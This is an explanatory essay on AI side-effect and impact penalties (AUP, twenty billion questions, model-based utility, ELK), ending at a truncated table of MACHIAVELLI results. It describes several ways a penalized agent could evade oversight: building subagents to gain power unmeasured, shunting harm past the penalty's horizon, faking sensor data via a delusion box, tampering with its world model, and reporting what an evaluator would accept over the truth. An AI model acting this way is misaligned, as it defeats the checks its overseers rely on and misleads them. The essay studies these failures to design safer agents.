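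Three days after Armstrong's summary, Turner responded by dropping the separate auxiliary rewards and penalizing the agent for becoming better able to pursue its *own* goal. Because an agent builds a subagent to serve that goal, he thought it could no longer gain real power while keeping the measured quantity level. Armstrong answered with a subagent whose behavior depends on when it is finished. If finished on schedule, it holds the agent back for one turn before pursuing the goal, but if finished one turn late, it starts at once. Continuing to build and pausing for a turn then have the same expected value at every step, so the penalty never registers an increase.

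Armstrong concluded that an agent can undermine AUP whenever it can restrict its own future actions. Turner basically agreed, but he expected the problem to be a fixable flaw in how AUP measures inaction, because earlier objections had turned out that way. He was not especially confident about the larger project, and at the end of his series he gave a 25% chance that any simple formula for avoiding catastrophe exists. His revision would also narrow the penalty. In an office, for example, leverage over the finance director would count only if it helped to empty the inbox.

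### Influence spread over many systems

In Armstrong's examples, an agent deliberately gains power through another agent. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) describes how people could lose influence without any AI system seeking power. People currently steer economies, states and cultures partly through explicit choices, such as votes and purchases, and partly implicitly, because these systems need human work. Labor has received about 60% of US national income for over a century. Governments need taxpayers, officials and soldiers, and even a dictatorship needs guards who follow orders.

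This implicit influence is leverage in the sense defined above. Even if guards never refuse an order, a government will behave differently when it knows they could. If machines replace the guards, that leverage is lost, though there may be no visible change at the time. Kulveit and colleagues compare this to states that rely on oil revenue, which depend less on their citizens and tend to be less responsive to them. Attempts to help can shift the problem elsewhere. If a state supports people who have lost their jobs to AI, it preserves their income but gains economic leverage over them.

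According to the paper, all of this could happen while each AI system does exactly what its owners ask, which is a problem for any penalty on a single agent's actions. A commenter in the 2018 discussion had raised a similar worry about a world that AI makes ever faster and more complex until people have little idea how to steer it. The commenter asked in what sense this would involve more impact than the help people wanted from AI. Turner replied that an impact measure could at least limit how far each agent pushes the world, and that a good one would ensure that many agents together have no more impact than the sum of their individual allowances.

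AUP can miss an effect that several agents cause together. Suppose five companies in a town each have an assistant that could take over the bookkeeping, and the local college will stop training bookkeepers if at least three of them do so. If all five do, AUP compares what each assistant does with a world in which it alone does nothing and the other four go ahead. The college closes the course either way, so the closure adds nothing to any of the five penalties, even if the college's course list is one of the features. The same thing happens in a unanimous vote under majority rule, where no single voter could change the result, although together they decide it.

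Measuring influence for society as a whole avoids this difficulty. Kulveit and colleagues propose tracking AI's share of GDP separately from labor and capital, the fraction of major corporate decisions made mainly by AI systems, and the complexity of legislation, as a sign of whether people can still understand the law. They admit that such measures lack an external reference point. Ordinary indicators could also look excellent for a long time, because people may get richer while their influence declines. These measures are for governments and researchers, and an individual agent could not use them to work out what its own actions had contributed.

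Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, criticises the thesis for treating technology as the driving force and people as passive. In Kulveit and colleagues' paper, he argues, the feedback loops all make matters worse and society slides towards catastrophe without much opposition, whereas historically people have reinterpreted, resisted and redirected new technologies. Kulveit and colleagues do consider resistance, but expect economic pressure to spill over into politics and culture and weaken that resistance. Jedlička makes a good case that the slide isn't inevitable, but his historical analogies are mainly illustrative, so they don't show how strong the resistance to AI will be. Another critic thought that power would more likely end up concentrated in a few people, or in misaligned AI systems, than slip away from humanity as a whole.

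Public resistance would help AUP less than one might hope. It resembles Turner's approval incentives on a larger scale, but a backlash against AI in general would also affect a well-behaved assistant. If the backlash would happen regardless of what one assistant does, it doesn't change the difference between that assistant's action and the no-op.

### Evidence from real conversations

To study how people hand decisions to AI, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, used an automated, privacy-preserving tool to rate 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's assistant Claude. They looked for conversations that could give users a distorted picture of reality, replace their value judgments with the AI's, or lead them to act against their own values. In some, users asked Claude over 50 to 100 exchanges what to write to a romantic partner, and appeared to send its messages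 word for word. A few later regretted it, saying things such as "it wasn't me".

Severe cases were rare. Fewer than one in 1,000 conversations had the potential for the most common severe type, a distorted picture of reality. Rates were higher in conversations about relationships and lifestyle. Among conversations that users had given feedback on, moderate or severe cases became more common between late 2024 and late 2025, although this could be because different users were giving feedback.

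These numbers are only indirect evidence about leverage. Sharma and colleagues rated single conversations, mostly for the *potential* to disempower someone, and their definition concerns what happens to a user in a given situation, not what the user is still able to do. Someone who relies on an AI for every decision but gets accurate, congenial advice would not count as disempowered, even though the AI would have a great deal of leverage over them.

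Users gave a thumbs-up more often than average to conversations with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment. This is the most important finding for AUP because approval incentives rely on people objecting when an AI gains too much influence over them, and these users tended to approve instead.

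## Effects outside the agent's view and effects that come late

Some effects are missing from the agent's features simply because they happen in another room, or next year. What a penalty on those features does about them differs in four cases:

- The agent can't see the effect but could infer it from what it remembers.
- The effect is out of view, and nothing the agent could later observe would reveal it.
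- The effect comes late, but within the period that the agent's planning covers.
- The effect comes after that period.

### Effects in another room

Suppose the hallway robot pulls on a cable that runs under the bedroom door, and the lamp at the other end falls over. One auxiliary reward gives 1 for every step in which the camera shows a standing lamp. The camera shows the hallway whether or not the lamp has fallen, so the fall doesn't directly change this reward. But the robot could drive to the bedroom, ten steps away, and look at the lamp from then on. With γ = 0.95, doing so would be worth 0.95^10 × 20, or about 12, if the lamp is standing, and 0 if it isn't. An accurate penalty therefore includes a change of about 12 for this reward, even if the robot never visits the bedroom again.

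To compute this, the robot has to remember that the cable leads to the lamp. A Q-network that takes only the current image as input has no such memory, so it learns an average value over all the cables that look alike. If half of them led to a lamp during training, the learned value is about 6 for pulling one and 12 for doing nothing. The difference is then 6 for every cable, which is too low when the cable leads to a lamp and too high when it doesn't, so the robot has no reason to choose the harmless cable.

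AUP's formal definition assumes that the agent observes the full state. In *Open Problems in Negative Side Effect Minimization*, Schimpf and Fluri criticize current side-effect penalties for this assumption, but they think it may matter less for AUP because an agent can learn a value function without observing everything. That seems right, although the cable example suggests that the agent's memory then limits how accurate the value function can be.

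Memory doesn't help if the effect can never come into view. Suppose the robot knocks a pipe loose under the bath and floods the flat below, which the robot can never enter. If no sign of the flood could ever reach its camera, the zero-penalty result applies. The robot might know enough about plumbing to predict the flood, but its auxiliary rewards depend only on camera images, so the prediction would not change the penalty.

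### Did the SafeLife penalty register anything off screen?

SafeLife looks like a good test because the agent sees only a window of 25 by 25 cells centered on itself, which may not cover the whole board. The agent earns reward for building gray patterns or removing red ones, but nothing for leaving green patterns alone, so damage to the green patterns counts as a side effect. Turner and colleagues measured this damage by comparing the green cells at the end of an episode with where they would have been without the agent. An agent that disturbs nothing scores 0, and each disturbed pattern adds about 4.

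The table compares AUP with an agent that the researchers trained in the same way but without a penalty:

| Task | Side effects, relative to no penalty | Task reward, relative to no penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Build patterns on a static board | 27.8% | Higher |
| Build patterns on a static board with more green cells | 63% | Lower |
| Build patterns while "spawners" create random yellow cells | 39% | 111% |
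| Remove red cells from a static board | About 75% | About the same |

These are good results, but almost all of the damage probably happened in view. *SafeLife 1.0* (Wainwright and Eckersley, 2019), which introduced the game, uses benchmark boards of 26 by 26 cells that wrap around at the edges. The window shows 625 of the 676 cells, all but one row and one column, and the agent can bring either into view with a single step. Turner and colleagues don't give the size of the levels they generated, but they call the game screen of 350 by 350 pixels the "full" state, which suggests that they thought little or nothing was hidden.

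The agent can also create or destroy only adjacent cells, and in the Game of Life a change spreads by at most one cell per step. On a benchmark board, a disturbance would take at least 12 steps to reach the hidden row if the agent stood still, or six if it walked away. An effect that began out of view and stayed there was therefore practically impossible.

Further evidence comes from a much cruder penalty, which counts the cells that differ from the starting state and ignores what the agent could do later. On the static board with more green cells, and on the one with red cells to remove, this penalty reduced side effects more than AUP did, but the agent also earned less reward. Those boards evidently don't require indirect registration. With spawners on the board, so many cells change by themselves that the agent with the crude penalty usually earned no reward, while AUP did well. But the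 AUP agent also finished those episodes in about two thirds of the time, so it had less opportunity to do damage.

Turner and colleagues warned that an agent may have "more spatially distant effects" that its auxiliary values don't reflect. A narrower window would be a better test of this. According to SafeLife's documentation, *Safety benchmarks for reinforcement learning*, researchers can give the agent a larger or more restricted view. A window of 9 by 9 cells would show 12% of a benchmark board. Researchers could then compare damage to cells that were in view when they changed with damage to cells that were not, for agents with and without memory. If AUP reduced both kinds of damage, that would be evidence that it registers out-of-view effects indirectly.

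In later work on SafeLife, *Safety Aware Reinforcement Learning (SARL)*, Miret, Majumdar and Wainwright (2020) trained a separate "safe agent" whose only goal was to avoid side effects. They then penalized the main agent when its action probabilities were very different from the safe agent's. This worked about as well as subtracting a side-effect penalty from the reward, and a safe agent trained on one task could guide agents on other tasks without retraining. The researchers also tested on 100 levels that they hadn't used for training, whereas the AUP results come from the training levels. But the safe agent learned from a side-effect signal that the game supplied at every frame, so the experiment doesn't show which side effects a penalty would cover if it were computed only from the agent's own view.

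### How quickly late effects lose weight

Discounting by γ^k leaves late effects with these shares of their weight:

| Delay in steps | γ = 0.95 | γ = 0.97 (SafeLife) | γ = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.60 | 0.74 | 0.90 |
| 100 | 0.006 | 0.05 | 0.37 |
| 1,000 | 5 × 10⁻²³ | 6 × 10⁻¹⁴ | 0.00004 |

Discounting also limits the penalty for late effects. Suppose an action changes nothing in the features for the first k steps, whichever policy follows. The rewards after the action and after the no-op can then differ only from step k on. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, the discounted rewards from step k on add up to at most γ^k/(1 − γ), while the largest possible attainable utility is 1/(1 − γ). So a late effect can change an attainable utility by at most a fraction γ^k of that maximum. With γ = 0.95 and a delay of 100 steps, the change is at most about 0.12 out of 20.

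A thousand steps take less than three hours if the mail assistant acts every ten seconds. At that rate, a working year of 250 eight-hour days has 720,000 steps, and γ would have to be about 0.999999 for an effect a year away to keep half its weight.

A γ that high makes learning harder. Wainwright and Eckersley chose 0.97 for SafeLife because larger values made it hard for the agent to explore. A SafeLife agent loses points when its finished patterns fall apart, so its expected gains and losses tended to cancel out over a long period. With smaller values, agents often got stuck guarding what they had already built. They tuned this value for the task reward. Designers could choose another γ for the auxiliary rewards, but a Q-network would still need many examples of actions followed by their consequences a year later.

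Some late effects come with an early sign. If the assistant renews a contract that binds the company next year, a confirmation arrives today, and the penalty can reflect its arrival. But the confirmation is the same whether the contract will cost the company $500 or $500,000. Unless the difference in cost shows up soon enough, the penalty is practically the same for both renewals.

SafeLife has a test for lasting damage, though Turner and colleagues left it for future work. In its navigation levels, the agent has to get past yellow and green patterns to reach an exit. The yellow patterns are random and soon grow back after a disturbance. The green ones oscillate and tend to collapse or turn chaotic if the agent walks through them. The immediate damage is similar, so a safe agent needs foresight to prefer the yellow patterns. Wainwright and Eckersley's agents didn't show this preference. Even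 a mild penalty on changed cells almost completely stopped them from finding the exit, without making them any safer.

The benchmark's scoring covers a much longer period than the agent considers. It samples 1,000 states from the end of the episode onward, both with and without the agent's actions, and compares the average patterns. At γ = 0.97, an effect that appears only at the end of that period has almost no weight in the penalty.

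Delay is also a practical problem for current AI agents. *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (2026), a survey of agents that work for minutes, hours or days, describes how small early errors can grow into severe failures whose cause is hard to trace. Adjusting λ while the system runs, as Overman and Bayati do, can't prevent a late harm that nobody has noticed yet.

### Why one step isn't enough

A penalty can also miss an effect that comes after only three steps, if the agent could still prevent it. *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of an agent that puts a vase on a conveyor belt.

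Suppose the vase falls off the end of the belt and breaks after three steps unless someone removes it. An auxiliary reward gives 1 for every step in which the vase is whole, and γ is 0.95. One step after the robot puts the vase on the belt, the vase is still whole, so comparing the two states directly shows no damage. Comparing attainable utilities shows none either, because the robot could take the vase off again, so the attainable utility is 20 whether the vase is on the belt or on the table. The robot then does nothing, which never incurs a penalty, and the vase breaks.

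This problem doesn't arise if nobody can prevent the harm. *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2020) also mentions an agent that drops a vase from a high-rise building. A direct comparison of states one step later would miss this harm too. But no policy can save a falling vase, so the agent's attainable utility drops as soon as it lets go, provided it has learned what happens to falling vases.

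The 2018 paper's remedy is to compare *inaction rollouts*, the simulated waits after the action and after a no-op, at every later step. Write V_i(s_k) for the attainable utility of auxiliary reward i after k simulated no-ops from state s. The *rollout value* of s is a weighted average of these:

$$RV_i(s) = (1-\gamma)\sum_{k=0}^{\infty}\gamma^k\, V_i(s_k)$$

With the vase on the belt, the robot could still save it at k = 0, 1 and 2, so the attainable utility is 20 each time. From k = 3 on, the vase is broken and the attainable utility is 0. The rollout value is 0.05 × (20 + 19 + 18.05), or about 2.9. With the vase on the table, the rollout value is 20. The difference of about 17.1 counts toward the penalty as soon as the robot puts the vase on the belt.

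The version of AUP with rollouts that Turner and colleagues tested in 2019 compares them at a single later step. This is simpler, but it misses anything that happens after that step. If that step were only two no-ops ahead here, the robot could still save the vase, and the penalty would be zero. The weighted average has no cutoff, but it discounts later steps, so if the belt took 100 steps to carry the vase to the end, the difference would shrink from 17.1 to 0.12.

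Rollouts have not become standard. In 2025, Tong and colleagues still chose a baseline that replaces only the last action with a no-op, because it penalizes each action only once and never penalizes doing nothing.

### Which past to compare with

Even a perfect rollout doesn't solve the problem of the open front door, because closing the door afterwards doesn't cancel the penalty for opening it. Krakovna and colleagues (2020) therefore recommend comparing with a world in which the agent has done nothing since the start of the episode. The vase is whole in that world, so the agent has a reason to close the door.

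That comparison brings back the incentive for an agent to undo its own work. According to Lindner and colleagues, Krakovna and colleagues address this by rewarding the agent for every state in which the task is complete, so that it would lose reward by undoing the task. Lindner and colleagues raise three objections. A reward high enough to stop the agent from undoing its work may also make it ignore the harm that follows from completing the task. Many tasks, such as keeping an inbox tidy, are never complete. And an agent that keeps collecting reward after it finishes has a reason to avoid being switched off. They conclude that the field needs a new baseline that lets the agent close the door but not put the rescued vase back on the belt.

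Long simulations are also unreliable. If a model predicts each step correctly 99% of the time and its errors are independent, it gets a whole 100-step rollout right only 37% of the time. Schimpf and Fluri argue that the accumulated uncertainty makes rollouts impossible to compute properly, and that a comparison from the start of the episode is affected most. "Impossible" seems too strong, because the penalty needs only the difference between two rollouts, and errors that affect both equally cancel out. For example, an assistant that mispredicts how many newsletters will arrive next month makes the same mistake with or without the misleading summary.

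Errors don't cancel in chaotic systems, where a tiny change can eventually alter almost everything. Lindner and colleagues point out that in such systems even ordinary movements lead to a very different world from the one that follows a no-op. A strong penalty then stops the agent from acting at all, and a weak one may fail to prevent real harm. Lindner and colleagues suggest comparing the probabilities of outcomes instead of single simulated futures, an idea from earlier work by Armstrong and Levinstein. SafeLife's scoring does something similar when it averages over 1,000 states. Such averages can distinguish a change in the climate from a change in one day's weather, which hardly matters.

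### Immediate and long-term penalties

*Towards a New Impact Measure* (Turner, 2018) divides time into long periods called *epochs* and calculates two penalties for each action, rather than discounting late effects gradually. For the *long-term penalty*, the agent imagines taking the action and then waiting until its plan would have ended. It compares what it could attain over a fixed number of steps after that with what it could attain if it had waited all along. For the *immediate penalty*, it makes the same comparison right after the action. The design applies the larger of the two penalties.

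Each penalty covers something that the other can miss. Renting extra computing power for an hour lets the mail assistant pursue most goals better during that hour, but the advantage is gone by the end of the epoch, so only the immediate penalty registers it. Only the long-term penalty fully registers a misleading summary that the assistant could still correct but doesn't.

In a gridworld called Beware of Dog, the agent has to reach a goal without running over a moving dog. An agent that could simulate the whole board didn't step into the dog's path until near the end of its plan. If it had stepped in earlier, the simulated wait would have left it standing in the dog's way and increased the penalty.

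A simpler agent learned its Q-values by trial and error. Turner noted that this method can't compare the results of waiting for more than one step, so it can't reproduce the long-term penalty. The same limitation appeared in the off-switch world, where people shut the agent down after two turns and one step of waiting was too short to include the shutdown.

Because the planning agent is cautious, someone could switch it off halfway through its plan without causing an accident. But this caution also rules out plans that are safe only if the agent finishes them, so Lindner and colleagues propose simulating the agent's actual policy instead of inaction. The penalty would then depend on the agent later acting as simulated, and would no longer protect against an interruption.

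### Postponing the impact

Any penalty that ends at a fixed time gives the agent a reason to let harm happen afterwards. In a 2018 post, Turner calls this *impact shunting*. The agent uses some mechanism to delay an impact until the epoch is over, or even until after the extra steps covered by the long-term penalty. Discounting creates a similar incentive without a fixed end, because a harm 1,000 steps away adds almost nothing to the agent's penalty.

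Designers can extend the period. Turner already wanted epochs to be far longer than the time over which the agent should plan, and the immediate penalty can cover an epoch only if it extends at least that many steps ahead. A longer period makes shunting harder, because the delaying mechanism has to work for longer, but it also requires the agent to predict more of the future.

Turner's main reply was intent verification, the extra penalty for actions that don't make the agent's own goal more attainable than doing nothing would. This would probably exclude a device whose only purpose is to delay an impact, because building it doesn't help empty an inbox. But some actions help now and cause harm later without any such device. If the quickest way to deal with a supplier's message is to accept a five-year contract, accepting it passes the test because it brings the assistant closer to an empty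 inbox. The company will still be paying long after the epoch ends.

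## Scoring the world instead of the sensors

Looking further ahead doesn't help when an effect never reaches the sensors, as when the hallway robot floods the flat below. Designers could instead define auxiliary rewards on facts about the world, such as whether the floor downstairs is dry or whether the manager knows about the deadline. Those facts could come from the AI's probability estimates for a list of variables people have chosen, the hidden state its world model infers, or the scores of outside judges.

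### Twenty billion questions

In *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences*, Armstrong and Levinstein (2017) proposed describing the world with millions or billions of unrelated variables and penalizing an AI for changing how likely their values are. They called this idea "twenty billion questions". Their examples include the air pressure in Dhaka, the night-time brightness of the South Pole and the closing numbers of the Shanghai stock exchange. An AI could hardly gain great power without disturbing some of these variables.

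The AI maximizes u − μR, where u is its task utility, R is its impact and μ is a weight like AUP's λ. To define R, Armstrong and Levinstein imagine that the signal that switches the AI on must pass through an unstable gas, which has a tiny chance of blocking it. X is the event that the signal arrives, and ¬X is the event that it doesn't. The AI is almost certain to be on, but because ¬X has some probability, the AI can estimate what the world would be like if the signal were blocked.

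Comparing complete worlds doesn't work, because every possible world either contains the active AI or doesn't, so its probability is zero in one of the two cases. Armstrong and Levinstein therefore group together all worlds in which the listed variables have the same values. If V is one such combination of values, the impact is

$$R = \max_{V}\,\left|P(V\mid X) - P(V\mid \neg X)\right|$$

Comparing probabilities keeps chaotic effects from counting as impact. Suppose the AI makes breakfast for a capricious voter on the day of a very close election. The voter gets apricots instead of biscuits, votes for Alice instead of Bob, and Alice wins. Nobody could have predicted this from the breakfast, so Alice's chance of winning was about the same with the AI as without it. A *plan* to get Alice elected would have changed that chance.

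The AI estimates the probabilities itself, so nobody has to measure these variables, and the method can cover facts that no sensor shows. If the list includes whether the floor downstairs is dry, the flood counts toward R once the robot can predict it. AUP's zero-penalty result doesn't apply, because R isn't computed from observation features.

Armstrong and Levinstein gave this formula only as one option, and it is poor at detecting influence on a single hidden fact. Suppose the list has 100 yes-or-no variables that behave like independent coin tosses. Each combination of values then has probability 2^−100. If the AI permanently fixes one variable, the probability of each combination changes by only 2^−100, so R is practically zero. Even if the AI fixed 90 of the 100 variables, R would be only about 0.001. The formula might detect a takeover of the whole world, but it would not detect the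 deception of one manager.

Naiff and Goel (2023), in *Low-impact agency*, adapt the idea to the step-by-step setting of AUP. One penalty they suggest is the expected size of the largest difference in any single variable between the actual world and a baseline world. This penalty detects a single changed fact, but it may also count differences due to chance. Two independent coin tosses differ half the time, so with 100 such variables the largest difference is almost always 1, even if the AI does nothing. Comparing probabilities separately for each variable would detect a single changed fact without counting chance differences, because making one coin always land heads changes its probability of heads by 0.5, while doing nothing changes no probabilities.

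### Choosing the list

Somebody still has to decide which variables matter. Naiff and Goel describe an AI that notices it has very slightly unbalanced the Earth, which will shift the orbits of the planets within a billion years. Killing everyone on Earth would be trivial by comparison if effects were measured by the mass they displace. A list chosen without regard to what people care about can therefore rank effects absurdly. Designers define an impact measure on some representation of the world, such as a list of variables. Krakovna said on AXRP that an impact measure probably can't be both useful and independent of human values, but she didn't think this was a fatal problem, since preferences could enter through the representation.

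In 2018, Armstrong argued that repairing AUP leads back to this list. To remove the mirror-image goals in his proof about subagents, designers would have to choose goals that measure real changes in the world, which he noted is almost exactly twenty billion questions.

He was right that a list of variables is needed again, but AUP would still add something to it. Twenty billion questions compares what will probably happen, and leverage that the AI never uses may not change any variable. Attainable utility can register that leverage, so measuring it for rewards defined on the listed variables would cover both hidden facts and unused leverage.

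The baseline is harder to get right. If the baseline is a world where nobody ever switched the AI on, any visible work counts as an impact. Designers could start with a very large penalty weight μ, so that the AI does nothing, and lower it until the AI does something useful. Armstrong and Levinstein warn that a single small reduction might take the AI from inaction to danger, skipping the safe range. A safe range may not exist, because news that the AI had done anything could affect economic policy or the future development of AI.

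One remedy is to leave the AI's output out of the comparison. If the AI sends a message O, then R compares worlds with and without the AI in which the *same* message appears. A backup system sends random messages when the AI is off, so that O is always possible. This penalizes every other route of influence, but Armstrong and Levinstein stress that it doesn't make the message itself safe. This exemption would be disastrous for the mail assistant, because its output is the misleading summary, and the penalty would ignore any false belief that results from reading it.

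Their better suggestion is to compare worlds in which the task succeeded. Suppose the AI recommends one of a thousand stocks, or a random generator picks one if the AI is off. If the chosen stock beats all the others, people announce that the advice was good. The penalty compares a world in which the AI's advice was good with one in which a random pick was lucky, so the AI gains nothing by rigging the market.

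For the mail assistant, designers could compare days when it emptied the inbox with days when a human temp did. If the temp usually passes deadlines on, the manager is much more likely to be unaware of a deadline after the assistant's misleading summary than on the temp's days. The penalty would include this difference if the list includes what the manager knows.

A commenter on *The mathematics of reduced impact*, an earlier forum post about the same kind of measure, thought the approach was dangerous because an AI with a huge penalty on changes to the world might build nanotechnology on a massive scale to cancel out its own butterfly effects and force the world back onto its old path. Comparing probabilities weakens this objection. Unpredictable effects incur no penalty, so the AI has no reason to cancel them, though it still has a reason to cancel predictable ones. Armstrong and Levinstein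 also concede that an extremely powerful AI could take over and set the variables to whatever values it liked, although they intended the list to stop the AI before it got that far.

### Scoring the agent's own model

When people list the variables in advance, the AI's world model only has to estimate them. *Model-based Utility Functions* (Hibbard, 2011) considers agents that have to learn what the world contains. Hibbard began with his dogs, which were out of sight as he wrote, but which he believed were resting in the kitchen and judged reasonably happy. He based that judgment on his mental model, not on anything he could see or hear at the time.

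Hibbard's agent computes utility in two steps. It first looks for the model m that best explains its history h of actions and observations, with a preference for short programs. It then works out which hidden states z the world may have gone through according to that model, and averages the utility over them:

$$u(h) = \sum_{z} P(z \mid h, m)\; u_m(h,z)$$

This removes the incentive to use the delusion box because h includes the agent's own actions. Suppose the mail assistant programs such a box to show a budget with the training fund intact. In the assistant's model, the box causes the picture, so its estimate of whether the fund is intact doesn't change. In the earlier example, control over the features made every attainable utility the same after a misleading summary as after a no-op. If the reward depends on the model's estimate instead, the summary again lowers the attainable utility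 by about 7.2.

In the first of Hibbard's two small examples, the world consists of three on-off variables. The agent sees two of them and gets a point whenever it correctly guesses the third. It can overwrite its own observations, but at each step there is a 1% chance that the world departs from its usual pattern, and an agent that had overwritten its observations would lose track of the world. Hibbard proves that the agent leaves its observations alone. In the second example, the agent gets 87.5% of the available points if it watches the world and 50% if it doesn't.

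In both examples the agent earns points for correct guesses, so it always benefits from good observations. Most auxiliary rewards wouldn't work that way. If the reward is the probability that the training fund is intact, the assistant gains nothing by faking the budget, and it gains from checking the budget only if this helps it protect the fund. Hibbard similarly notes that in a fully predictable world, an agent places no extra value on observing once it has learned the model. Model-based rewards remove one incentive for self-deception but give the agent little reason to keep its sensors working.

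Auxiliary rewards that score the world let AUP register effects that leave no trace. Suppose an auxiliary reward is the model's probability that a branch office is open at each step. A committee that keeps no minutes will decide whether the office closes 20 steps from now. The misleading summary lowers the chance that the office stays open from 0.7 to 0.4, and nothing the assistant does later can change the vote. With γ = 0.95, the attainable utility falls by about 2.2. It would not change if the rewards were on mailbox features.

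This requires the assistant to foresee how the summary will affect the vote. The assistant could also try to keep its penalty small by preventing its model from learning about the damage. Naiff and Goel assume that the agent doesn't tamper with its own world model. Armstrong and Levinstein warn designers against defining the AI's probability estimates as the output of some physical box, since the AI could alter the box. Hibbard proved that an agent will not rewrite its own utility function, but the proof assumes that nothing in the environment can read or change the agent's program.

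### Finding the right variable

A reward on the model's state is useful only if it is attached to the right part of that state. *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning* (2016) gives an example in which a model-based utility function fails to prevent self-delusion. If the function scores the reward signal *after* it has passed through the delusion box, the agent gets the highest utility in states where the box is cheating. Hibbard replied that his utility functions were different in spirit, which is true, but the mathematics doesn't guarantee the difference. If the designers' phrase "the training fund" gets attached to the figure on the screen instead of the money, the assistant is again scored on its sensors.

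Hibbard suggested giving the agent a description, such as a person's name, address and photographs, which a program would match to something in the learned model. He acknowledged that the description might match nothing, in which case the agent fails or keeps learning in case a match appears later. His own example avoids this problem because the description is "the variable that is not observed", and there is only one such variable.

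In *Eliciting latent knowledge*, Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) turned this into a well-known research problem. They imagine an AI that guards a diamond. A prediction model forecasts what the security camera will show after each possible plan, and the AI carries out a plan whose forecast looks good to people. Some plans replace the diamond with a fake or tamper with the camera. To forecast the video correctly, the prediction model must in some sense contain the information that the diamond will be gone. Eliciting latent knowledge (ELK) means training the prediction model to report such facts.

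The natural approach is to train a "reporter" to answer questions from the prediction model's internal state, using cases simple enough for people to know the answer. The prediction model might represent what is at each point in space, while people think in terms such as "in the vault" or "in a robber's pack". Training could produce a *direct translator*, which finds the diamond in the model's representation and converts its location into human terms. But it could also produce a *human simulator*, which answers with what a person would believe after watching the video.

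Both reporters give the same answers in every training case that people label correctly. If people mislabel a case, training favors the simulator, because it reproduces the mistake. A reporter asked whether the manager knows about the deadline might likewise learn to report what an auditor would conclude from the files.

ARC, the Alignment Research Center where Christiano and colleagues worked, called the mapping between an AI's model of the world and a person's the core difficulty. In 2021 they hoped to make significant progress within a year, but nobody has found a general solution. Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, proved that one large class of methods can't guarantee success. The argument is roughly this:

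1. Suppose the evaluator's judgments are correct in every training situation but wrong in at least one other.
2. During training, "give the true answer" and "give the answer the evaluator would accept" then lead to exactly the same best behavior.
3. A training method that is indifferent between equally capable agents has no basis for choosing between the two, so it may produce the agent that simulates the evaluator.
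4. That agent gives wrong answers in the situation where the evaluator is wrong.

If the evaluator also makes mistakes during training, and the mistakes follow a pattern that the agent can learn, every agent that performs optimally in all situations will simulate the evaluator.

The main theorem shows only that a dishonest agent *may* result, not that one is likely. It doesn't rule out methods that look inside the network and favor one agent over another that behaves identically. But Friedl and colleagues assume that the AI and its designers already use the same variables, which sets aside the translation problem that ARC considered central. So ordinary feedback can't guarantee honest reports even when that problem is solved.

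Experimental results are more encouraging than the worst case. According to *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026), earlier studies found that language models can often estimate whether their own answers are correct, and that their internal activity can reveal whether a statement is true even when the text is misleading. In *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025) trained models to use a piece of information while denying that they had it. One model wrote replies that fitted a female user but denied knowing the user's gender. The most effective way to uncover the secret was to write the first words of the model's reply and let it continue.

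But these researchers had planted the secrets, so they could check whether they had found them. Designers usually have no such check on an assistant's estimate of what a manager privately believes.

AUP might avoid the translation problem altogether. Its auxiliary rewards were never supposed to mean anything, so designers could use random functions of the model's internal state, as the 2019 experiments did with the board, without having to locate "the manager's belief" in the network.

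This seems worth testing, but it has weaknesses. A model of an office represents a huge number of things, and few random functions would depend much on a single belief about a deadline. The meaning of the internal state also changes as the model learns, so a reward that depended on the training fund last month may depend on something else today.

### Replacing Q-values with judges

Overman and Bayati let outside judges supply the scores. Their method keeps AUP's comparison with a cautious baseline action, written a₀, but replaces each Q-value with a number from any source, such as a small language model that has instructions to look for dishonesty. If q_i is the score from judge i, the penalty for action a in situation s is

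$$\Delta(s,a) = \sum_{i=1}^{N}\left|\,q_i(s,a) - q_i(s,a_0)\,\right|$$

The agent chooses the action with the highest U(s,a) − λΔ(s,a), where U is its own estimate of how useful the action is. After each step it observes a loss ℓ between 0 and 1, which is high if the action did harm, and updates λ:

$$\lambda_{t+1} = \lambda_t + \eta\,(\ell_t - \alpha)$$

Here α is the rate of harm the designers will accept, and η sets the size of the adjustments. With α = 0.1 and η = 0.1, a harmful step with a loss of 1 raises λ by 0.09, and a harmless step lowers it by 0.01. One harmful step therefore balances nine harmless ones, so the long-run rate of harm ends up at 10%.

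Overman and Bayati prove an upper limit on the average loss. Let λ̄ be the value of λ above which the agent always chooses the baseline, which they assume is harmless. If λ starts at λ₀, not too far above λ̄, the average loss after T steps is at most

$$\alpha + \frac{(\bar\lambda-\lambda_0)/\eta + 1}{T}$$

This holds whatever situations the agent encounters, even if an adversary chooses them, but the guarantee is weak at first. With a target of 5%, η = 0.1, λ̄ = 0.8 and λ starting at zero, the average loss can be as high as 14% after 100 steps. After 10,000 steps it is at most 5.09%.

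To isolate the benefit of adjusting λ, they used a gridworld in which animals are plentiful in summer and scarce in winter, and kept ordinary Q-values as the scores. The agent with the adjusted λ earned a reward of 70, compared with 62 for the agent with a fixed λ, at nearly equal rates of harm (22.9% and 22.5%). The agent with a fixed λ was too cautious in winter, at one point waiting for 33 steps in a row.

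### Judges in a text adventure

A more relevant test used MACHIAVELLI, a benchmark that Pan and colleagues built in 2023 from professionally written choose-your-own-adventure games. At each step the player reads a passage and picks from about five options. The benchmark has labels for 13 kinds of ethical violation:

- killing, physical harm, non-physical harm and intending harm;
- deception, manipulation, broken promises and betrayal;
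- stealing, trespassing, spying, vandalism and unfairness.

The 13 violations cover several kinds of influence that observation features tend to leave out, such as deception and manipulation. MACHIAVELLI also has labels for power-seeking, but Overman and Bayati counted only the violations. A player who becomes indispensable to a ruler through honest advice would gain a lot of leverage without committing any of them.

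The agent was Claude Sonnet 4.5, and five copies of a smaller model, Claude Haiku 4.5, served as judges. They scored each option from 0 to 10 for harm prevention, honesty, respect for autonomy, fairness and trust. The games have no "do nothing" option, so the baseline was whichever option had the fewest violations. The loss counted only violations in excess of that minimum, so the agent incurred none when every option was equally bad. The table gives averages over ten runs of 100 steps in each of two games:

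| Setting | *Hero of Kendrickstone*: violations | Reward | *Pendragon Rising*: violations | Reward |
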